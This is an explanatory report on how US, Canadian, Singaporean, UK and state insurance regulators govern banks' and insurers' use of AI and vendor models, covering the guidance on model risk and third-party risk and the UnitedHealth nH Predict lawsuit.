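On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method and excluded simple arithmetic and rule-based software. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which leaves out the great majority of American banks. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually numerous or complex.

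Two other changes matter more for AI. The agencies said that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they also excluded generative AI and agentic AI (which takes actions as well as producing answers) from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management is supposed to determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

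Because of the footnote, the guidance applies when a lender scores applicants with conventional machine learning but not when it uses a foundation model, even though foundation models are harder to validate. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, and the replacement does not cover an agent like the one FIS is selling.

The agencies acknowledge that a vendor might not give a bank the code, data or methodology behind a product, but say the principles still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the product's design, development data and performance, and checking that it stays accurate. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes these expectations as streamlined.

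The wording has also become softer. In 2011 the agencies wrote that banks "should require" developmental evidence from the vendor, and a bank's negotiators could quote that to a reluctant vendor. In 2026 the agencies describe what sound practice "includes", which gives negotiators weaker support for demanding that evidence.

The agencies advise banks to consider the combined risk from models that share "common assumptions, data, or methodologies". A bank that runs its loan system, fraud checks and customer service on one foundation model has this risk, but the footnote excludes that model from the guidance.

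In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, the OCC wrote that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". More than seven months later, the request had apparently not appeared. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which lists the agency's bulletins up to 2 December, does not include one.

### What still binds a bank

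The agencies can still act against a bank for breaking the law or for an "unsafe or unsound practice" that results from poor model risk management. Unsafe or unsound practices are one of the main grounds in federal banking law for ordering a bank to change its conduct or pay a penalty.

The OCC and the FDIC have recently made this ground harder to use. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) explains that, under a rule in force since 2 November 2026, a practice must be contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation". It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve has no such rule and applies its own standards.

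Whether the $60 million loss would be material depends largely on the lender's size. If a bank earns 1% of its assets each year, the loss would cost a bank with $3 billion in assets two years of profit, and one with $300 billion about a week's. Both banks could have wrongly refused the same number of applicants.

The requirement about accepted standards is also hard to apply to generative AI, because the agencies exclude generative AI from their guidance on models. An examiner could still rely on industry practice, or on an obvious failure such as never testing the model on a loan application. In a less obvious case, the examiner might struggle to name the standard the bank had broken.

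Regulators have a stronger basis for acting when a bank violates the law. Discrimination law applies to a lender no matter which company made its model. For an actual violation, the OCC or the FDIC can issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a formal finding that the bank has to correct. In August the OCC proposed limiting these findings to "substantive" violations, which would include patterns of violations and those requiring more than minimal restitution to customers. If the lender's refusals were unlawful, they would probably still count as substantive.

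If the refusals were mistaken but lawful, and the loss was small for a bank of that size, the examiner might be limited to a "supervisory observation", which the bank does not have to act on.

The OCC has also limited "lookbacks", in which a bank reviews past transactions to find what it missed. If the failure concerns suspicious activity, the review will normally cover a year or less. For example, if a fault in FIS's agent hid suspicious payments for eighteen months, the OCC would not usually order the bank to review the first six months.

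Federal rules require banks to make their service providers agree by contract to protect customers' information, but no equivalent rule requires banks to obtain a promise that a model's answers will be accurate.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the government's official name for artificial intelligence under an executive order issued that autumn. The OCC prepared the document with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it. The framework covers uses including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic AI than to older kinds.

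The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, even if the technology is simple. For example, the OCC says a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By this reasoning, a model that automatically rejects borrowers would deserve more scrutiny than FIS's agent, which leaves the decision to an investigator.

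The OCC placed third-party and vendor risk, one of the sixteen components, under assurance, together with testing, documentation and internal audit. Assurance concerns evidence that a bank's controls continue to work, so vendor risk fits there sensibly, because a supplier can change its product after the bank has approved it. But an examiner using the framework examines the bank, so the bank has to produce the evidence even when only the provider has it.

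Other components of the framework also deal with suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may adapt its validation to its reliance on "third-party or continuously updated models", and its internal reports may cover concentrations, which could include heavy dependence on one provider. The bank may also reassess a use of AI after a material change. A new model version would often be a material change, but the bank can reassess its use only if it knows about the new version.

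Almost every item in the framework is something a bank "may" or "could" do. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which sets no enforceable standards. Morrison Foerster still sees it as a guide to what examiners may consider. Many banks will probably prepare for questions about these items, because few want to be unable to answer an examiner.

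The framework also covers only banks that the OCC supervises, so FIS's first two customers could face different questions about the same agent running on the same model. BMO's American bank, with far more than $30 billion in assets, has a national charter, so the OCC supervises it. Its Canadian parent is subject to a guideline that does cover AI. Amalgamated Bank, with well below $30 billion, has a New York charter, so the FDIC and the state supervise it. State examiners have had their own AI playbook since September 2026.

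### Guidance on suppliers, 2023 and 2026

Separate guidance covers third-party risk management. The federal agencies issued the current version in June 2023 and organised it around five stages: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. Federal Reserve governor Michelle Bowman declined to support it. She pointed out that the Fed's earlier guidance had come with implementation aids and tools, as regreport.info's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023) recorded.

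The agencies advised banks negotiating a contract to consider, among other factors, whether the supplier's liability cap was in proportion to the loss the bank might suffer, and whether the bank would have to indemnify the supplier against other people's claims. The lender's contract looks bad on both points, because the cap is 5% of the lender's loss and, under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the lender would also have to indemnify the provider.

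The agencies did not forbid such a contract, but they expected a bank with little bargaining power to understand the resulting risks and decide whether it could accept them. The guidance does not seem to have changed providers' standard terms, since OpenAI capped its liability at twelve months' fees both before the guidance and two years after it. Large banks may have used the guidance to negotiate better terms in private.

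On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, proposed a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares it with the 2023 version. These are the main differences for a bank buying AI:

| Subject | 2023 guidance | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
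| Structure | Five stages of a relationship | Four broad components of risk management |
| Contract terms | List of factors, including indemnities and liability limits | No list |
| Suppliers needing most oversight | Those supporting "critical activities" | Those in "higher-risk" relationships |
| Inventory of suppliers | Covers every third party | "May be useful", but can omit low-risk suppliers |
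| Bank's own risk assessment | No stated deference | Examiners consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" |

The bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities for it. Like the 2023 version, the new guidance would not be binding.

The definition of a higher-risk relationship fits AI poorly. It covers relationships that, "if disrupted", could lead to a "non-trivial" violation of law or regulation or materially harm the bank's finances. That describes a cloud service that goes down better than it describes the lender's model, which kept running and appeared normal while giving wrong answers. An examiner could read "disrupted" broadly enough to include such a failure, but a bank might not when it decides which suppliers to watch.

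The agencies would also let a bank accept a supplier that does not allow site visits or withholds some requested information, if other factors compensate. They had financial start-ups in mind, but a large model provider could rely on the same passage.

More promisingly, the agencies would recognise joint arrangements, such as a consortium of banks that assesses suppliers together. This suits model-level failures well, because a hundred lenders using the same foundation model now have to test it separately, often with too little data to find a small fault. A consortium could pool its members' past loan applications, pay for much better tests and bargain with the provider on their behalf.

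The FDIC is similarly planning for an independent body to help certify whether banks' suppliers meet federal guidelines on third-party risk, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Every bank would then rely on the same tests, so a gap like the one in OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update would mislead all the banks at once.

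The agencies extended the deadline for comments on the proposal from 16 November to 16 December 2026, as Newsroom America reported in November. The 2023 guidance stays in place until they finish the new version.

### Whether lighter guidance helps banks

In a comment to the White House's science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, argued that clarifying SR 11-7 would reduce barriers to adopting AI. It also called the existing guidance "an effective foundation" for managing model risk, including with AI. The agencies went further than clarifying the guidance and removed generative AI from it.

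The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (May 2026), which sets out trade groups' joint observations and recommendations for the agencies, describes both banks and their suppliers as relying on the 2023 guidance to offer modern services. One of its complaints is inconsistent application. A shorter text that leaves more to judgment might make that worse, because examiners would have less shared guidance to work from.

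The best argument for lighter guidance is that SR 11-7 did not fit foundation models. It was written for models with identifiable variables and a stable version, and a bank that tried to apply it literally to a foundation model could spend months producing documents without learning much about the risk. Some banks would have given up on useful tools as a result. The agencies may also be right that detailed rules written in April would have been out of date by December.

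The American Banker column accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI, and the bank will have to invent an answer. If the AI fails, the bank's contracts limit what it can recover from vendors, and its insurance may exclude the loss. The column overstates one point when it argues that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory force because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had classified it as a rule. The office decided only that the agencies should have submitted the document to Congress.

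Like the column, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks have to deal with the risks whether or not the agencies publish guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried and thinks examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

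Both may be right about a large bank, which has its own validation staff and can keep using the methods of SR 11-7 where they work. But a small bank buys most of its technology, has little bargaining power and may have nobody who can judge a foundation model. A list of contract terms from its regulator gave it free legal advice and a reason to insist on those terms. Losing the list saves it some paperwork but makes it harder to negotiate with suppliers.

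*The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, says that banks and regulators need to understand what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model, suffers an outage or becomes difficult to replace. A bank can prepare for these events, but the provider has much of the relevant information.

### Examining the supplier directly

Regulators can already get some of that information under the 1962 Bank Service Company Act, which lets a federal regulator examine certain services that another company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The OCC reminded suppliers of this in November 2025 when it asked for comments on small banks' dealings with them, according to Hudson Cook's *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks' Engagement*.

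The agencies use this power mainly on companies that run banks' essential systems. In September 2026 they announced closer supervision of "core providers", the companies that keep banks' central account records. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the agencies' complaint that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on their suppliers. FIS is a core provider, so examiners could plausibly review its work on the Financial Crimes AI Agent.

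Banks generally want regulators to pay more attention to suppliers. In January, the American Bankers Association urged the OCC to modernise how it supervises third-party risk and examines third-party providers (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision*, 2026). Banks have reason to support this, since examining a supplier could save each of its customers some work.

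Whether the Act covers a model provider is less certain. It covers bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and "similar functions" performed for a bank, as well as some other financial services. Estimating a borrower's chance of default sounds like a statistical function, so if a bank buys a model directly and uses it for that purpose, a regulator would have a reasonable case for examining the service. The case would be weaker if the bank used the same model to draft marketing emails.

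The Act is also harder to apply to Anthropic when a bank buys the agent from FIS, because the bank's contract is then with FIS and not with Anthropic. The Act applies to services that a bank causes another company to perform "by contract or otherwise", and a regulator could argue that "or otherwise" covers a subcontractor. Anthropic could reply that it supplies a general product to FIS and performs no services for the bank.

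Even if the regulator won that argument, it might not get the most useful evidence. The Act concerns the performance of the service, but the provider trained its model before the bank became a customer. The provider could therefore show examiners how it runs the API and protects the bank's data, but refuse to share its training records. The warning signs in the GPT-4o case were in such records. A regulator could answer that it cannot judge a lending service without knowing how the provider tested the model. That seems right, but a court might have to decide.

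The power also does not cover a company merely because it supplies an insurer or hospital, and the NCUA has long lacked an equivalent power over credit unions' suppliers. European law goes further by letting authorities directly oversee critical technology suppliers to financial firms.

An examination would not compensate the lender either. Regulators can share their findings with the banks that use a supplier, but they treat examination reports as confidential. If examiners traced the wrongful refusals to how the provider trained the model, the lender would normally need the regulator's permission to use their report in arbitration.

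## Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which oversees federally regulated banks and insurers, included AI in its guidance on models, whereas American regulators excluded generative AI from theirs. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) dates from 11 September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It states that "institutions are accountable for their use of models" and makes no exception for models that another company built.

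### Who and what the guideline covers

The guideline applies to banks, life insurers, property and casualty insurers, trust and loan companies, and the Canadian branches of foreign banks and insurers. The 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions, so insurers are the main addition. Some insurers in Quebec will also have to follow a guideline that the provincial regulator issued in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *Model Risk Governance for Financial Institutions*, the two guidelines are largely consistent, but OSFI's addresses AI more explicitly.

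OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that processes input data to generate results. A summary of a loan file is a result, so the Canadian definition covers summarization, which SR 11-7 might not have covered.

Institutions complained that *Guideline E-23* was too broad. OSFI, the supervisor, replied in the accompanying letter that the breadth was intentional. Some institutions had asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of ChatGPT, such as summarising documents or writing marketing emails. OSFI left that to each institution's risk ratings. A model with negligible risk can stay out of the inventory and avoid most of the requirements.

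The guideline settles only the first of the four questions about a loss, which is whom the supervisor holds accountable. It does not set what the provider owes the bank or give a refused borrower a right to sue.

### One foundation model from purchase to retirement

Suppose the lender with the $60 million loss is a Canadian bank that has not yet started using its model. It first has to identify the model. OSFI expects institutions to survey their business periodically for models, including those from vendors. The lender can easily find a model it bought directly, but it may not notice when a supplier adds one to software the bank already has. OSFI's July bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests requiring suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI. Institutions can ignore that advice, because OSFI's *Technology Risk Bulletin* page describes such bulletins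 as sound practices rather than regulatory expectations.

The lender then rates the model's risk before taking its controls into account. It considers the size of the loan portfolio, the model's complexity and autonomy, and the effect on customers. It can do most of this alone. OSFI wants a "standalone" rating for any model from outside, so the lender cannot just adopt someone else's rating. OSFI was thinking partly of subsidiaries that use a parent company's model, but the same reasoning applies to foundation models. A provider's finding that its model is safe for general use does little to help the lender judge the risk of using it to refuse mortgages.

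The inventory needs six basic entries for every model, such as its owner, developer and origin, and eleven more if the model's risk is not negligible. The lender can fill in most of them, including the approved uses and the date of the next review. It needs the provider to supply the model's version, data sources and dependencies, and some of its limitations. If the lender uses a label such as chatgpt-4o-latest, which switches to newer versions over time, it may not know which version to enter.

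OSFI does not specify whether one foundation model that does ten jobs counts as one model or ten. Listing it ten times would let the lender rate each use separately, but could hide the fact that all ten uses would fail together. The entry for dependencies is probably the best place to record that they share a model.

Next, someone independent of the model's developers has to review it. A bank that did not build the model can easily find independent reviewers, but they will have trouble learning enough about it. They can test the model from the outside, but OSFI also expects the development data to have a documented origin and to represent the people the model will assess. Only the provider could show that the data meets those expectations.

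The lender may still approve a model with known weaknesses if it has either measures that compensate for them or a justification from the people responsible for the model. For example, it could have an employee check every refusal, restrict the model to small loans or set aside capital for losses. The lender can take these measures on its own, but only for weaknesses it knows about. A provider facing a claim could later use the approval file to argue that the lender knew about the weakness and accepted it.

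Once the model is running, the lender has to monitor its performance and outside changes such as version updates. If the model changes, the lender should review it again and approve the change before adopting it. To do this, the lender needs notice from the provider and access to both versions at once. Even a review that finds nothing can be useful, because it gives the provider time to fix bugs. OpenAI fixed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol in three days, so a bank that spent a week reviewing the model before switching would have avoided it.

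The lender also needs a plan for when the model becomes unavailable, gets worse or fails. It could return to human underwriters, but 1,000 applications a month would take about six of them working through eight files a day each, and the lender may have moved those people to other work. A second provider's model would be faster, but the lender would have to review that one too.

Finally, the lender retires the model. OSFI expects it to keep the old model and its documentation for a time as a benchmark or fallback. A bank that uses a model through an API cannot do this, because the provider holds the weights and decides when to withdraw the model. The bank can keep its own instructions, inputs and outputs, but if a refused applicant complains two years later, it may be unable to run the application through the same model again. To do so, it would need the provider to preserve the old version,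 or need to have chosen a model whose weights it can download.

### Contracts, audits and exits under Guideline B-10

The lender has to get most of what it needs from the provider through a contract, and a separate guideline, B-10, covers such contracts. B-10 took effect on 1 May 2024, according to Mondaq's *OSFI Released New B-10 Guideline on Third-Party Risk Management*. Formally titled OSFI's *Third-Party Risk Management Guideline*, it makes the institution accountable for services it outsources and for the risks from its suppliers' subcontractors.

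OSFI lists fourteen subjects that contracts with high-risk and critical suppliers should cover, including performance measures, subcontractors, insurance, termination and prompt notice of incidents. The contract should also let the bank and OSFI evaluate how the supplier manages its risks, or appoint an independent auditor to do so. After an incident, the bank should ask the supplier to find the root cause and share the results. If the lender's provider agreed to this, the lender might get the evidence it could not find in its own files.

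The bank also needs an exit plan for these suppliers that lists its triggers and the alternatives, with their costs and timelines. The plan should have separate steps for a planned exit and a sudden one, such as when the supplier becomes insolvent.

The fourteen subjects do not include liability caps or indemnities, although the 2023 American guidance mentions both. B-10 includes an item on who pays for a security breach but none on who pays for wrong answers. A bank could therefore cover all fourteen subjects and still recover only 5% of its loss.

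B-10 also has an exception for standardised contracts, which suppliers impose with little room for negotiation. OSFI does not expect these contracts to contain the fourteen provisions. The bank should assess the risk, formally accept it where necessary, and consider protections such as backup arrangements. OSFI's examples are utilities, internet providers and financial market infrastructure, but a model provider's click-through terms seem to qualify too. A small trust company could truthfully say it had no choice but to accept such terms, though an examiner might object that a large bank could have negotiated.

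### What institutions asked about black-box models

OSFI consulted on a draft of E-23 from November 2023 to March 2024. Many of the questions were about vendors' "black-box" models, whose workings the institution cannot see. OSFI gave these answers:

| What institutions raised | OSFI's answer |
|---|---|
| How should they manage black-box models from vendors? | Follow B-10, and validate and monitor each model according to its risk |
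| What if a vendor will not share enough documentation? | No accommodation; each institution must make sure it gets enough |
| Could they validate a vendor's update after deploying it? | No grace period, but an institution may allow limited, specific uses before validation ends |
| Does a foundation model inside a supplier's product count? | No specific rule, but a review should include models that feed into the product |
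| Could vendor models face lighter development requirements and stricter review? | No reduction in expectations |
| How can they validate a product with proprietary methods and huge, changing data? | Have controls to assess whether its responses are appropriate |

The fourth question describes the FIS agent almost exactly. If BMO's Canadian parent used the agent, OSFI would expect the bank's review to consider Claude, and BMO would probably have to ask FIS for the information, which FIS might not have either.

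The last answer is the most practical, because a bank can test responses without seeing the weights. The answer on documentation is much harder to put into practice, because a bank cannot make a provider hand over its training records. If the provider refuses, the bank has to manage without them or not use the model.

### Reaching the provider through its customers

OSFI chose this design partly because it supervises financial institutions and the guideline is meant to work for an actuarial table as well as a foundation model. Its *Backgrounder* explains that E-23 does not prohibit any modelling approach, so that institutions can innovate while managing the risk. The institution also chooses what the model does, and OSFI leaves it to decide whether a vendor's model suits that purpose.

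OSFI and FCAC, Canada's financial consumer agency, warned in their earlier *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report* that the consequences could be severe if a model fails and nobody has taken responsibility for the third party's work. They also acknowledged that checking a vendor is difficult, because it takes technical expertise and vendors want to protect their intellectual property.

OSFI's *FIFAI II* report of March 2026 raised the practical objection that institutions are accountable for third-party services but have "little control" over whether suppliers meet their expectations. The report gives the views of participants in a forum that OSFI helped to run, and is not guidance. Even Canada's largest institutions may have limited leverage over contract terms, transparency and how long a supplier takes to fix a problem. The lender's $3 million would be 0.01% of sales for a provider with, say, $30 billion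 in annual revenue.

I think the objection is right about any single bank but weaker when applied to all institutions together. From May 2027, every federally regulated bank and insurer will have a reason to ask for similar documents, and a provider could prepare one set for all. The law firm DWW (2026) expects the guideline to affect suppliers as well as institutions. B-10 also allows pooled audits, which would spread the cost.

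OSFI makes no allowance for unwilling vendors, which helps because an exception would have rewarded providers for withholding documents. B-10's exception for standardised contracts does reward providers that refuse to negotiate, because banks can more easily accept their terms.

Some people in the industry would rather regulate the providers directly. In a survey in OSFI's *FIFAI II* report on an October 2025 workshop, participants could choose two ways to reduce third-party risk. Legislation on AI service providers came first with 52%, and common testing and certification came second with 44%. Only 4% chose mandatory incident reporting, although it could have warned the lender about its faulty model. The survey is weak evidence of wider opinion because the workshop had just over 50 participants, many from institutions that would benefit if the burden shifted to providers. The Global Risk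 Institute's *Strategic Actions for AI-Enabled Financial System Resilience* similarly proposes designating critical AI providers as essential financial infrastructure.

OSFI may add to its own rules first. In October 2026 its superintendent, Peter Routledge, said it was considering an AI "safety code" with minimum standards for financial institutions (Chouiekh, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*). OSFI had no draft yet, but consultation could begin as early as spring. The code would apply to institutions, so it would still affect model providers only through their customers.

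### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies and take effect a year later, with phased implementation (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). Institutions are accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). The authority plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026).

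The United Kingdom's equivalent, SS1/23, has applied since 17 May 2024. It is narrower than E-23 because it excludes insurers and covers only banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a foundation model that produces text. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which issued it, expects a firm to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has met the firm's own validation standards.

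All three supervisors therefore leave it to the bank to get what it needs from the provider. Since 2024, the UK has also had a separate regime that sets service and resilience standards for suppliers critical to the financial system. Participants in the Canadian workshop recommended it as an example to follow. Like the American proposal's definition of a higher-risk relationship, resilience standards are better suited to outages than to wrong answers from an AI model.

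## Insurance companies that decide claims and prices with outside models

Canada put its insurers under the same guideline on models as its banks. American insurers answer mainly to the states, so the federal bank guidance generally does not cover them. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts laws and bulletins that each state can issue as its own. Its main document on AI is the model bulletin it adopted on 4 December 2023 (NAIC, 2023). By late 2025 about half the states had issued the bulletin, mostly with small changes, and a few others, including New York and Colorado, had written their own rules.

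### The model bulletin

According to the bulletin, existing laws against unfair trade practices, unfair claims handling and discriminatory pricing apply to insurers regardless of the tools they use. The bulletin creates no new law. Its definition of an AI system includes software that generates text or images, so it covers the foundation models that American bank regulators left out of their guidance.

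Under the bulletin, an insurer's decisions must at a minimum not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". The insurer is therefore answerable to its regulator for a level of accuracy that model providers decline to promise. If the image bug in GPT-6 Sol had led a car insurer to underpay claims, the regulator could have called those payments inaccurate, even though the bug was OpenAI's. A few bad estimates over three days would probably not lead to a penalty, however, because unfair-claims laws usually require a general practice or a knowing violation.

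The bulletin says each insurer should have a written programme for the AI it uses in regulated decisions, whether built or bought. Senior managers should run the programme and answer to the board. Controls should be stricter where consumers could suffer more harm, but the bulletin defines harm by its "adverse economic impact". That definition works for a car claim, but it leaves out the medical harm a patient could suffer if a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment.

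Before buying a system, an insurer should check that decisions made with it will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. The contract should, "where appropriate and available", give the insurer audit rights or independent audit reports and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. The word "available" weakens this considerably, because an insurer that accepted a vendor's standard terms could truthfully say it was never offered audit rights.

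Examiners can still ask for the contract, the insurer's checks on the vendor and its test results. They may look at the vendor's warranties, but the NAIC did not list liability caps or indemnities among the terms of interest.

The law firm Alston & Bird says several states have been piloting a standard set of questions about insurers' AI systems, data and governance. Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026) reports that the pilot was due to run through September and that adoption was planned for the NAIC's autumn meeting.

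### Registering the vendors

An examiner who wants to know how a vendor built its model normally has to ask the insurer, which may not know. An NAIC working group has been looking for a way for examiners to ask the vendor directly. Its first draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework* (2025), was dated 9 December and combined vendor registration, access for regulators, and a filing process that each state could choose to use.

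Under that draft, vendors would have had to register before insurers could use their products in pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing, fraud detection or utilization review (how a health insurer decides whether care is medically necessary), according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). Minutes of a February meeting published by the NAIC (2026) confirm that the draft applied to all lines of insurance.

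In comments to the NAIC (2026) that February, the American Council of Life Insurers asked for a voluntary scheme limited to vendors of AI models. According to one letter, such a scheme would identify vendors that follow good practices while insurers remained accountable for compliance. Insurers have reason to be wary of compulsory registration, because if a vendor refused to register, every insurer relying on its product would lose it. By March the working group was considering industry comments that could narrow the registration requirements, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026).

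The next draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), dated 8 July, was much narrower. It covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, such as car and home policies, and registration is voluntary. The working group calls this the first phase of a broader framework. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records that the group took comments until 5 August.

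Even so, the July draft would put more pressure on vendors than the bulletin does. A vendor that registers commits to answering regulators' questions by set deadlines. If any vendor fails to give a regulator requested information about a model, the regulator may prohibit insurers from using that model to price or underwrite property and casualty policies in the state. The vendor could then lose all those insurers as customers for the model, while refusing information to a single insurer risks losing only that one.

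A senior leader at each registered vendor would also have to attest every year that the vendor's models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them for these purposes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms contain nothing like this. The maker of a general-purpose model would find it hard to make this promise honestly, because compliance depends heavily on what the insurer does with the model.

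It is doubtful that such a company would count as a vendor. The draft defines a pricing model as one built to develop insurance rates, and an underwriting model as one designed to inform or automate an insurer's decisions about risks. A foundation model is neither, although an integrator's product built on it could be. The provider might still count as a vendor if it supplied "pricing data", which includes the output of other companies' models. If a foundation model scored the condition of roofs from photographs and an insurer used the scores in its pricing, a regulator could argue that the provider was supplying pricing data. The provider would reply that the insurer or integrator had produced the scores, using the model as a tool.

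Vendors would have to report material changes, including the retirement of a model, to the registry. Insurers that use the models need this information, but the draft gives access to regulators and does not mention insurers, who would still have to get notice through their contracts. The NAIC would share material marked confidential only with states that have the authority to keep it confidential, which gives vendors' trade secrets some protection.

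The July draft shifts some of the duty to explain a model to the company that supplies it, but insurers still bear the losses if the model fails. They "remain fully responsible" for compliance and must still validate each model for their own business. The draft doesn't cover claims or health insurance, where the best-known dispute over an insurer's use of an outside model arose.

### Why policyholders sue the insurer

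A policyholder has a contract with the insurer but usually not with the company that made the model, so the simplest lawsuit over a refused claim is for breach of the policy. The policyholder has to show that the policy covered the loss and that the insurer did not pay. They do not have to explain why the insurer got it wrong, and the insurer cannot use a fault in the model as a defence.

The other common claim is bad faith. Most states require insurers to handle claims fairly, and a breach can lead to damages well beyond the unpaid benefit, sometimes including punitive damages. Often the policyholder must show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for denying the claim and either knew this or did not care. Relying on an untested model could help prove this. The duty comes from the insurance relationship, so most courts do not extend it to outside companies that help with claims, though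 some make exceptions for a company that acts much like an insurer.

People who get health insurance through a private employer usually cannot bring a bad-faith claim, because federal law displaces it. They can generally recover the benefit itself and perhaps their legal fees.

Insurers face an unusual problem when they try to recover losses from the provider of a faulty model. Suppose the model causes a home insurer to refuse 500 valid claims of $20,000 each. Once the fault is found, the insurer pays the $10 million, but it already owed that money and can hardly call it a loss caused by the model. Its real losses are interest, legal costs and any damages for bad faith, which the provider would probably say its contract excludes as indirect. Policyholders won't complain if a model errs the other way, by paying invalid claims or pricing policies too low, but those errors cost the insurer money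 directly.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

On 14 November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued the company in federal court in Minnesota over a tool called nH Predict. (In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people.) nH Predict is a predictive model, not a foundation model, that compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care they will need after leaving hospital.

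Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it did not cover the services he received after it denied coverage. Other plaintiffs also paid for their own care or went without it, and they allege that the denials led to worse injuries and, in some cases, death.

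The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who deviated from the model's estimates. They also allege that when patients won an appeal, UnitedHealth quickly denied them again.

The most quoted figure in the UnitedHealth AI-denial lawsuit is the plaintiffs' allegation that patients overturn more than 90% of denials on appeal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes how social media posts have turned this into a "90% error rate". But the figure covers only denials that patients appealed. If 1,000 patients received denials, ten appealed and nine won, the reversal rate would be 90%, but nobody would know how many of the other 990 denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says that part of it appears to rest on data from the whole Medicare Advantage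 market.

UnitedHealth Group, by contrast, says in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's discharge and choose when to review the case. The company says that nurses and therapists who work as care coordinators can approve care, but only physicians can deny it, and that they do so without relying on the tool.

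Both accounts could be partly true. If the tool's estimate determines when a coordinator reviews a patient, it also influences when a physician is asked to consider ending coverage, even if the physician never sees the estimate.

### The claims that survived

The plaintiffs brought seven claims under state law. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (13 February 2025), Judge John Tunheim allowed two to proceed against UnitedHealth, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. The covenant is a promise that the law reads into contracts, and the claim that UnitedHealth breached it is separate from the claim for insurance bad faith. The judge excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-stage appeals process, partly because UnitedHealth allegedly paid any insurance claim that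 got near the end of it, which would have kept every case out of court.

The other five claims failed because the Medicare Act overrides state law on subjects that federal Medicare standards cover. To decide the bad-faith claim, the court would have had to judge whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable, but federal rules already govern how plans make coverage decisions. The contract claims avoided this problem because UnitedHealth told members in its documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions, so the court only has to determine whether the company did what it promised.

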